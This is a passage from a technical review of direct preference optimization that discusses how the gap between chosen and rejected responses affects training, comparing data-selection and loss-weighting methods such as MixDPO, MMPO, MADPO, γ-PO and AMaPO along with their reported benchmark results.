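| DPO, weak over weaker responses | 64.5 |
| Imitating its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

The gains from DPO are small, at 0.6 and 0.4 points. The contrast with imitation is more convincing, especially on the weak responses, where imitation lowered performance by 7.8 points and DPO did not lower it.

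Geng and colleagues showed the effect more clearly in a toy experiment that treated the number of bold section headings in a response as its quality. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings chosen over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The pairs trained the model to write more headings without setting a limit. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1.

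This result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO never changes the probability of a response missing from the data. The theorem can hold only if training adjusts each response's probability separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training can raise the probability of responses that are not in the data.

#### When chosen quality is a ceiling

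Another of their theorems helps explain why both groups could be right. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. The chosen responses come from a weaker model that is right 20% of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that is right 10% of the time. The ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for correct answers and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for wrong ones. With β = 1, the optimal policy is right 49% of the time, more often than any of the three models. A smaller β raises this optimal accuracy further, although real training stops long before reaching it.

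Suppose the rejected responses come from the model itself, which is right 30% of the time. With β = 1, the reference model cancels out and the best policy copies the chosen distribution, so its accuracy falls to 20%. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that chosen quality limits what DPO can achieve. This special case doesn't apply when the rejected responses come from a weaker model.

They also tested a version of DPO in which the current policy keeps generating new rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, it reached a win rate of 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from imitating the best responses. Imitation worked because those responses were far better than what the model wrote at the start. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses were worse than the model's own, so only the difference between chosen and rejected responses could help.

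The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues mainly measured chat win rate, which probably rewards picking up the style of good responses, while Geng and colleagues mostly used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In Pan and colleagues' results, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 and 7.1 points but raised accuracy on school mathematics by only 0.7 and 2.8 points.

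#### Use at scale

Geng and colleagues applied their idea to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. The original recipe used responses to 271,000 prompts from models that included some with over 70 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o rate them cost about $10,000. The replacement took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without any ratings. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues report that the chosen response only has to be not much worse than what the model being trained already produces, and that beyond this threshold the size of the gap matters most.

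The Allen Institute for AI adopted the approach for its open reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that responses that no longer helped as examples to imitate became useful again when paired with much worse ones. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the chosen responses in these pairs contain reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the rejected responses contain reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This is a weaker test of the hypothesis than the Tülu experiment because the pairs have both a large gap and good chosen responses from a capable model, so we can't tell which made them useful.

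DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Its developers had not seen this drop with an ordinary model, and they fixed it by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks. Anyone who saw only the first run might have blamed the pairs.

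*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that taking all the responses from one strong and one weak model can work poorly. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 0.6 billion parameters to write new responses for an existing preference dataset. Across six settings, the average change over seven benchmarks ranged from −2.99% to +1.64% and was negative in three of the settings. Using a more varied set of models should make it harder for the policy to rely on superficial features.

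Geng and colleagues' theory may explain why such features matter. In a simplified setting, they prove that the difference between two poor teachers can point in the right direction even if each teacher is misleading alone, because their shared faults cancel out. A habit that only the stronger teacher has does not cancel, so if the larger model reasons better and also uses more bold text, the policy learns both, and bold text is easier to learn.

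### The gradient argument for small gaps

The case for small gaps starts from how much each pair changes the policy. For a pair with implicit reward margin m, the size of the DPO gradient is:

gradient size = β × σ(−m) × ‖∇[log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)]‖

The middle factor is the weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. Qi and colleagues add an argument from information theory. The policy predicts the label with probability σ(m), and the entropy of that prediction, which measures the policy's uncertainty, is highest at a margin of zero.

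| Implicit margin | Weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Both arguments imply that smaller positive margins are better, but they conflict on negative margins. As the margin falls further below zero, the weight keeps growing, but the policy's prediction that the label is wrong also becomes more certain. The gradient argument therefore favors the most negative margins, while the entropy argument favors those closest to zero on either side.

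The last factor in the formula also varies a lot between pairs, which violates one of the further assumptions both arguments need. In pair A, the child's dose, the two responses are identical up to a single digit, so the terms for the tokens before it cancel exactly. In pair B, the two explanations of the blue sky, almost every token contributes. The trivial pair B can therefore have a much larger gradient than the dangerous pair A at the same margin.

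Another assumption is that large gradients are useful. A larger gradient does more harm if the label is wrong. If annotators were as uncertain as the policy, the label provides little information, even if the entropy is high.

Finally, the formula uses the policy's own margin, while Qi and colleagues use the margin from a separate selector. The selector's margin can help only if it predicts which pairs the new policy will find hard.

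There is good evidence that it does. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models on ten different subsets of the data each, and recorded when the margin on each of 300 held-out pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The pairs reached that point in much the same order every time. But Gao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about what to do with the hard pairs.

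### Opposite choices from the same ranking

Gao and colleagues discard the pairs that Qi and colleagues keep. They measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss when it is held out of training. A high loss means a low or negative margin. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half, then repeat this twice with new splits and average the results. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest losses.

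In the Selective DPO experiments, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained without the hard pairs, on both UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset from Argilla. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easy to hard, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. Selective DPO reportedly raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. When Pang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, the raw win rate rose from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.37% to 8.85%. Longer answers therefore explain most of the improvement in that test.

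The advantage Qi and colleagues report is also small. Their 10% selections beat random selections of the same size by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate on four datasets. With a win rate of about 18% on 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so no single result is convincing, although all four differences are positive. Selection also saved time on one dataset, where scoring the pairs and training on the selected 10% took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

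They also report beating Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, which they call SDPO. But they describe it as favoring pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, when it actually ranks pairs only by held-out loss. They limited it to 10% of the data, far less than Gao and colleagues recommend. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which end of the ranking makes better training data.

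#### What negative margins do

Qi and colleagues' signed ranking starts with the pairs in which the selector scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, training on such pairs worked much worse than training on random ones. There is a hint of the same problem in Qi and colleagues' own tests, in which they trained reward models on different shares of SHP, the dataset of Reddit replies, always taking the pairs with the lowest margins first.

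| Share of SHP, lowest margins first | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

The lowest 5% gave by far the worst reward model. Lack of data may be part of the reason, but 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and a random 10% reached 68.8%. We would expect this pattern if many of the pairs with the very lowest margins are mislabeled and the next few percent are close but correctly labeled. Skipping the negative margins and starting at zero would test this directly. The outcome also depends on the selector, because one that rarely disagrees with the labels has few pairs with negative margins to select.

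Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explain why hard pairs do harm. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, saw no improvement, and concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong and the selector picks the better response 80% of the time. It will then give negative margins to 8% of all pairs because the label is wrong and to 18% because the selector is wrong. Among these pairs, 31% of labels are wrong, three times the overall rate. Flipping them all would raise that share to 69%. The test rules out that most of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, but a smaller share of wrong labels could still do harm.

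#### The same pair for different models

Gao and colleagues instead favor the explanation that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the resulting win rates. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The same pairs may therefore be hard for different models, with larger models able to use more of them.

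Capacity is not the only way that a pair's value depends on the model. Influence methods estimate the value of a training example from its effect on a trusted held-out set. For one small training step of size η on a pair, the change is approximately:

change in held-out loss ≈ −η × (∇L_held-out · ∇L_pair)

The dot product of a pair's gradient and the held-out set's gradient is positive when a step that improves the policy's fit to the pair also improves its results on the held-out set. Both gradients depend on the policy's current parameters, so the same pair can help one model and harm another, or help early in training and do nothing later. The margin affects only the size of the pair's gradient, so two pairs with the same margin can have opposite effects, and ranking by gap cannot distinguish them. However, computing this influence requires a gradient for every pair, a trusted held-out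 set, and new estimates as the policy changes.

### Imitating the chosen response

Small-gap pairs may give poor results because DPO is the wrong way to train on them. Pang and colleagues give an UltraFeedback example in which two responses complete a sentence about adding ideas to a brainstorming session, one with "INFUSE a few more ideas into" and the other with "INFUSE a few more ideas to". Both are rated 8. DPO has to raise the probability of one and lower that of the other, although the label carries almost no information. Training the model to imitate the chosen response avoids pushing down the probability of an equally good alternative.

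MixDPO sorts pairs by rating gap and trains with DPO from the largest gap down. When the gap falls below 0.5, it switches to ordinary imitation of the chosen response, using that response's average negative log-probability per token as the loss. About 12% of the pairs in UltraFeedback fall below this threshold. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

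| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| MixDPO, imitation below a gap of 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, imitation below 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, imitation below 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

MixDPO improved on DPO by about 5 points after length control but scored lower on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). Switching more pairs to imitation eliminated the gain. A model trained to imitate every chosen response in UltraFeedback, without any DPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 0.27%. These results fit Geng and colleagues' finding that imitation hurts when the chosen responses are weak. Imitation worked well in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where a reward model had first picked the best of several responses.

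The choice of measure mattered as much as the method. When Pang and colleagues used reward-model margins instead of ratings to decide which pairs to imitate, the length-controlled win rate was 7.05%, below that of ordinary DPO. When they simulated rating errors by swapping the hardest tenth of pairs with the next hardest tenth, MixDPO imitated the wrong group and its win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%. The two groups are adjacent in the ranking, so errors in the original ratings must already have put many pairs in the wrong group. If the method is this sensitive, its success with the original ratings is surprising. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

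## How a measured gap enters the training loss

Developers can keep every pair and let the size of the gap change the loss, instead of selecting some pairs and dropping the rest. Below, m is the policy's implicit reward margin, with β included, and g is the gap measured by a rating or a reward model. Plain DPO's loss, −log σ(m), doesn't use g.

### Offsets, soft targets and weights

An *offset* is an amount that the margin has to exceed:

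offset loss = −log σ(m − g)

Meta used this form for Llama 2's reward models, where m is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses and annotators' grades of preference strength set the offset. DPO with an offset (ODPO) applies the same form to the policy. SimPO's target margin is an offset with the same value for every pair.

A *soft target* replaces the certain label with a probability t:

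t = σ(γ × g)

soft-target loss = −t × log σ(m) − (1 − t) × log σ(−m)

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO) uses this loss. The constant γ converts ratings into the units of the margin, and the loss is lowest when m equals γ × g.

A *weight* multiplies the ordinary loss:

weighted loss = −w × log σ(m)

In the scaled loss of HelpSteer2-Preference, the weight w is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. *GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues, uses the absolute difference between the two responses' quality scores as the weight. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 3.6, twelve times that of a pair scored 3.2 and 2.9.

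The next table follows one pair with a measured gap of 2. With γ set to 1, the soft target is σ(2), or 0.88. The push is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step raises m. The last two rows show the margin at which training would settle if it could adjust this pair freely.

| | Plain DPO | Offset of 2 | Soft target of 0.88 | Weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at m = 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
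| Push at m = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Push at m = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Push at m = 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Final margin, all labels agree | no limit | no limit | 2 | no limit |
| Final margin, 12% of labels disagree | 2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2 |

At a margin of 1, the offset pushes almost five times as hard as the soft target, although both use the same measured gap. At a margin of 2, the soft target stops pushing, but the offset still pushes with half its maximum force. The offset makes the policy separate strong preferences more widely, but it doesn't set a target for the margin, so it is a poor way to make the margin equal the gap.

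The last row assumes that annotators compare many such pairs and prefer the better response 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 2. Plain DPO then reaches the right margin without using g. Adding the offset counts the gap twice, so the margin ends up almost twice as large as it should be. The soft target allows for noise that the labels already contain, so the margin ends up too small. A soft target suits data such as UltraFeedback, where the ratings also determine the labels, because those labels never contradict the ratings.

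### When the gap is wrong

Pair A, the two doses that differ in one digit, shows how a judge's mistake affects the losses. The table gives the push at the start of training, when m is zero. It uses the ratings invented earlier for the example pairs, without rescaling.

| | Rating gap | Plain DPO | Offset | Soft target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, judge does the multiplication | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
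| Pair A, judge overlooks the digit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair B, two correct explanations | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

If the judge overlooks the digit, it scores the two responses equally, and the weighted loss gives the pair no weight. This has one advantage, since the label is then a guess and may favour the wrong dose. If the policy has learned from other examples to favour the correct dose by 1, the soft target of 0.5 produces a push of −0.23, which trains the policy back towards no preference. The offset loss reduces to plain DPO, which treats the guessed label as correct.

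An exaggerated gap causes different errors depending on how it enters the loss. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the measured gap is 2. The soft target trains the policy to a margin of 2 and no further, while the offset keeps increasing the margin past 2. The weight is four times what it should be, but it doesn't set a target margin.

The units matter for the same reason. Huang and Goyal's reward model produced average margins of only 0.01 to 0.04. Margins this small would keep the policy almost unchanged if used directly as soft targets, and would have almost no effect if used as offsets. Weights are less sensitive to units because common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a factor shared by all pairs, so only the ratios between weights matter.

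Developers who use soft targets have to choose γ. An illustration in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* converts a rating gap of 9 into a target of 0.95 and a gap of 3 into 0.7, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.3. With a γ of 1.1, which the paper also plots, the gap of 3 would become 0.96. The paper tunes γ on validation accuracy, which is an indirect check because accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much.

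### Results for MMPO and GapPO

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback's ratings and on SHP's net votes. The table gives the models' scores on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
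| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO's gains are small on UltraFeedback and larger on SHP, where DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before training. SHP's preferences come from Reddit votes, which are noisy, and a soft target limits how far a narrow majority can move the policy. When the 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on UltraFeedback and used as a reward model, it scored 75.6% on RewardBench with MMPO and 73.0% with DPO, but its safety score was lower with MMPO, at 71.1% compared with 73.7%.

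Chang and colleagues report that GapPO consistently beat SimPO and three other methods on UltraFeedback with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They designed GapPO to improve how accurately a policy ranks pairs, but ranking accuracy can rise while the policy's answers get worse. They also report a higher rank correlation between the policy's rewards and the annotation scores. They call this calibration, but rank correlation measures only how well the two orderings agree.

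### MADPO: more weight for close pairs

Chang and colleagues concentrate training on large gaps because they consider small ones mostly noise. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes the opposite choice. His method, MADPO, treats small gaps as the informative cases and large ones as a cause of overfitting. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then uses that model's margin g to weight each pair:

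w = σ(c × g) / σ(g)

The coefficient c is largest for margins near zero, equals 1 at a threshold τ, and falls below 1 for larger margins. When g is −τ or lower, w is 1. One of Rho's experiments uses a maximum c of 4 and a τ of 7. The next table fixes c at 4 to show the weights for small margins.

| Reward-model margin g | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.13 |

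The weight for labels that agree with the reward model is never above 2. Much of the effect comes from negative margins, where MADPO gives almost no weight to labels that contradict the reward model. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer one response, a gap of 0.5. Plain DPO would settle at a margin of 0.5, but MADPO settles at 4 × 0.5 = 2, which corresponds to 88%. MADPO turns a weak majority into a clear preference, and it does the same to a weak preference that the reward model has backwards.

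MADPO gives full weight, as DPO does, to the pairs where the reward model most strongly favors the rejected response. Rho included this exception because the formula would otherwise give these pairs enormous weights, but they are also the pairs most likely to have wrong labels.

The exception also limits how much MADPO can reduce the target for easy pairs. Rho's derivation supports the claim that the margin settles at c × g only for gaps below τ, although he states it for every pair. Above τ, contrary labels keep a weight of 1, so the margin settles at g + log w. Since w is at least 0.5 there, the target falls by at most 0.69. With g = 8 and c = 0.25, it falls to 7.87, whereas c × g would be 2.

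Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 97,712 pairs and had Gemini 3 Flash compare summaries of 1,000 new posts. The judge saw each comparison in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The results are net win rates (wins minus losses) at five sampling temperatures:

- 30.9 to 35.0 points against DPO
- 64.8 to 68.0 points against IPO, a method from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that sets one target margin for all pairs
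- 2.2 to 11.3 points against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch

With 1,000 posts, a net win rate near zero has a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance.

Rho also tested each half of the method separately. Strengthening small-gap pairs alone gave a net win rate of 80 to 83 points against the starting model, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. Weakening large-gap pairs alone gave 48 to 52, as one might expect if MADPO barely lowers their targets. The full method beat the strengthening-only version by 5.2 points when the model always picked the most likely next token, but the two were about equal at higher temperatures.

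Rho acknowledges that one model family and one task are too little evidence for a general claim. The reward model also scored the pairs it had trained on, so it may have memorized some labels, which would make the gaps for those pairs look larger than they are.

### Adjustments based on the policy's own margin

MADPO fixes its weights before training. Other methods adjust the loss as the policy changes, using the policy's margin as the measured gap.

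β-DPO, from 2024, sets a new β for every batch. In Rho's account, the formula is:

β for the batch = β × [1 + k × (average log-ratio difference − h₀)]

Here k is a constant between 0 and 1, and h₀ is a threshold. Batches in which the policy already separates the responses well get a higher β, which limits how far the policy moves. A pair's β depends on the other pairs in its batch, so β-DPO also samples pairs with margins close to h₀ more often. Rho points out that β can become negative. With a base β of 0.1, k = 0.5 and h₀ = 1, an average margin of −2 gives a β of −0.05, and training favours the rejected responses.

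#### γ-PO

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own offset. Their method, γ-PO, calculates the offsets for a batch by balancing a low loss against nearly equal offsets. Lowering an offset reduces the loss most where the policy's margin is small, so pairs with smaller margins get lower offsets. Sun and colleagues regard small margins as a sign of ambiguous labels.

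A pair with a small margin can still get a stronger push than a pair with a large one. Suppose γ-PO lowers the offset of a pair with a margin of 0 from 3.5 to 3.0, and raises the offset of a pair with a margin of 5 from 3.5 to 4.3. The first pair's push falls from 0.97 to 0.95, while the second's rises from 0.18 to 0.33.

Sun and colleagues compare γ-PO to label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. Both methods reduce the gradient on ambiguous pairs, but their formula for ε equates the two losses instead of the two gradients. The formula gives a negative ε for a correctly ranked pair whose offset γ-PO has lowered, which would sharpen the label instead of smoothing it.

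To test γ-PO, researchers generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised length-controlled win rates by 1.1 percentage points for Llama 3, 1.9 for Mistral, 1.1 for Gemma 2 and 5.7 for Qwen 2.5.

The adaptive offsets probably don't explain Mistral's gain. Sun and colleagues' plot shows offsets between about 0.23 and 0.28. At a margin of zero, these give pushes between 0.557 and 0.570, so γ-PO treated the pairs almost exactly as a fixed offset would. The gain may come from chance or differences in tuning.

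#### AMaPO

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, also build on SimPO and use the policy's own margin, but they raise the offset where the margin is small. They argue that DPO and SimPO waste effort on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and that DPO also does too little about those it ranks wrongly. Their offset depends on the pair's SimPO reward difference r and on the batch's mean μ and standard deviation s:

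a = (μ − r) / s × μ

offset = β × e^a if a is positive, otherwise 0

In practice, the formula works much like a switch. Let μ and s both be 1 and β be 3, the value that worked best in testing. A pair with r = 1.01 gets no offset and a push of 0.27, while a pair with r = 0.99 gets an offset of 3.03 and a push of 0.88. At r = 0, the offset is 8.2 and the push is almost at its maximum of 1, so even larger offsets for worse-ranked pairs hardly change the push. If μ is negative, the formula reverses and gives the high offsets to pairs above the batch's average.

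The length-controlled win rates in the table are for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Mistral, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the margin to each pair. In the same tests, it scored 46.6% on instruction-tuned Llama 3, slightly better than AMaPO, but it did much worse than AMaPO on both base models.

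Deng, Feng and Lei write that removing any part of AMaPO makes it notably worse. On the base Llama model, each removal lowered the win rate. On the instruction-tuned model, three of the four removals raised the win rate, from 46.1% to between 47.1% and 48.6%, though the MT-Bench scores fell slightly. The highest win rate came from removing the rule that sets the offset to zero for well-ranked pairs, a rule central to their argument against overfitting.

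### Opposite advice and uneven tests

The methods differ both in where the gap comes from and in what they do with small gaps.

| Method | Source of the gap | Treatment of small-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MMPO | Ratings or votes | Target close to 0.5 |
| GapPO | Quality scores | Low weight |
| MADPO | Separate reward model | Stronger target |
| β-DPO | Policy, averaged over a batch | Lower β |
| γ-PO | Policy | Lower offset |
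| AMaPO | Policy | Higher offset |

MADPO strengthens the training signal from small-gap pairs, while γ-PO lowers their targets. The two approaches are compatible because MADPO uses the reward-model margin and γ-PO uses the policy margin. But it would seem more sensible to strengthen the signal from pairs with a small policy margin, where there is most to learn, and lower the targets for pairs with a small reward-model margin, where the label is least certain.

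γ-PO and AMaPO contradict each other more directly, because both measure the gap with the policy's length-normalized reward. Yet their gains over SimPO are about the same. On instruction-tuned Llama 3, γ-PO gained 1.1 points and AMaPO 1.4. On instruction-tuned Mistral, they gained 1.9 and 2.4. If opposite changes help equally, the direction of the change is probably not what helped.

The tests don't show which of the two methods is better. SimPO, the baseline for both, scored 54.3% on instruction-tuned Llama 3 in Sun and colleagues' experiments and 44.7% in those of Deng, Feng and Lei. This difference of almost 10 points is several times larger than either method's gain. Both groups trained on the model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, but labeled them with different reward models.

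An independent test of γ-PO found almost no benefit. *PLC-DPO* applied it to three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on seven sets of prompts. γ-PO's win rate against DPO averaged 50.7%, ranging from 46.0% to 53.1%. However, *PLC-DPO* proposes a rival method, so there was no incentive to tune γ-PO well.

### A separate scale for each prompt

An offset of 2 should mean the same on every prompt, but annotators are more erratic on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues therefore add a scale q for each prompt, where a higher q is meant to represent more noise. They set the offset g in proportion to the annotators' strength grade and test two formulas for the quantity inside the logistic function:

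advantage-only: m / q − g

whole-residual: (m − g) / q

The table shows how the two formulas treat a pair with a margin of 1 and an offset of 2.

| Scale q | Advantage-only: margin needed | Push | Whole-residual: margin needed | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.31 |

A noisy prompt requires a larger margin in the advantage-only version. In the whole-residual version, the required margin stays at 2, and noise only reduces how strongly training pushes the margin towards that value.

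The scale is hard to learn because most prompts have only one pair of responses. If the offset is 2, a true margin of 1 with a scale of 1 gives (1 − 2)/1 = −1, and a true margin of 0 with a scale of 2 also gives (0 − 2)/2 = −1. Khorasani and colleagues prove that several comparisons on one prompt can separate the margin from the scale if no set of scores for the individual responses could reproduce all the offsets. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 data meet this condition, and none in HelpSteer2 do.

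They therefore estimate q from patterns across prompts:

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five extra policies, each on four of the groups.
2. Each policy computes the margins for the group it has not seen.
3. A small network learns to predict q from the prompt, with values limited to between 0.5 and 2.
4. They freeze the network and train the final policy.

The network tends to assign a high q where the held-out margins are smaller than the offsets. The margins may be small because of annotator noise or because the prompt is difficult for the extra policies. Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q recovers the true noise.

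#### How response length distorts the scale

Implicit rewards are sums over tokens, so response length can also affect q. Khorasani and colleagues show this with two prompts that have the same offset, average response length and per-token difference in implicit reward. Suppose the offset is 2, the average length is 100 tokens, and a pair of 100-token responses has a margin of 2. On the first prompt, the responses in a pair are both 50 tokens or both 150 tokens long, so the margin is 1 or 3. On the second, they are both 90 or both 110 tokens long, so the margin is 1.8 or 2.2.

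The first prompt looks noisier only because its response lengths vary more. Without a penalty on extreme scales, the fit would give the first prompt a scale of 2 and the second a scale of 0.5, the limits of the range. At the required margin, the final policy would then respond a quarter as strongly to the first prompt as to the second. A penalty reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. Dividing each implicit reward by response length makes every margin equal the offset, so both scales stay at 1.

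Because this case is constructed so that both responses in a pair always have the same length, it doesn't show how common the problem is in real data. But it led Khorasani and colleagues to a length-normalized version of the whole-residual method, which gave their best results.

#### Several methods in one test

They compared these versions with earlier methods on HelpSteer3, using instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts. The 95% intervals are about ±3.4 points and account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs.

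| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Offset proportional to the strength grade | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| γ-PO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Advantage-only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual, length-normalized | 61.5% | 65.3% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, learning the scale improved the plain offset's result by only about 1 point, from 54.8% to 55.8%. With length normalization, it added almost 9 points to the 56.6% reached with a constant scale. Combining the learned scale with length normalization also gave the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, at 21.6% compared with 17.8% for the constant scale and 16.4% for DPO.

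β-DPO did so badly that its settings were probably unsuitable. On the larger model, its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's. In Rho's test, the same method came close to the winner, and in Sun and colleagues' it was slightly better than DPO. Khorasani and colleagues say that they did not retune every baseline exhaustively, so the table may understate the others too. Their own method also needs five extra training runs.

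The judge for these win rates was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that came last in Luo and colleagues' competition. It scored SimPO clearly above DPO on the larger model, while GPT-4.1 scored SimPO below DPO on AlpacaEval (15.3% against 16.4%). Both judges ranked the length-normalized method first, which makes that result more credible than the order of the other methods.

### Robustness to errors in the gap

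Most robustness tests of these methods flip labels but don't change the gap sizes. Sun and colleagues flipped 10% and 20% of the labels for Mistral and averaged three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard.

| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO with label-noise correction | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
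| SimPO with β-DPO's adjustments | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| SimPO with γ-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-PO had the highest average at each noise level, which Sun and colleagues present as robustness. But it also lost the most as noise increased. It started ahead and stayed ahead by less, so the test gives no sign that its offsets protect against wrong labels.

AMaPO should be more vulnerable to wrong labels, because when the policy correctly ranks a mislabeled pair, AMaPO treats the pair as a serious ranking error and applies nearly the maximum update. In their main experiments, Deng, Feng and Lei test new prompts and new responses, not flipped labels.

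Rho considers errors in the gap itself. He proves that if the reward model's parameters are slightly wrong, MADPO's loss on each pair is only slightly wrong, though a small error in the loss could still favour the wrong response in a close pair. He also flipped the labels of 30% of the training pairs, choosing ones with large margins, and turned off the usual limit on gradient size. MADPO's gradients grew by orders of magnitude unless it used its exception for strongly disputed pairs, which kept them close to DPO's. The test shows that training remains stable with the exception, but Rho did not report the quality of the resulting summaries.

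Pang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on wrongly ordered gaps. Their method, MixDPO, lost its lead over DPO when they misordered some of the small gaps. A similar test for the losses in this section would keep every label, add random errors of known size to the gaps, and measure how quickly the win rate falls.
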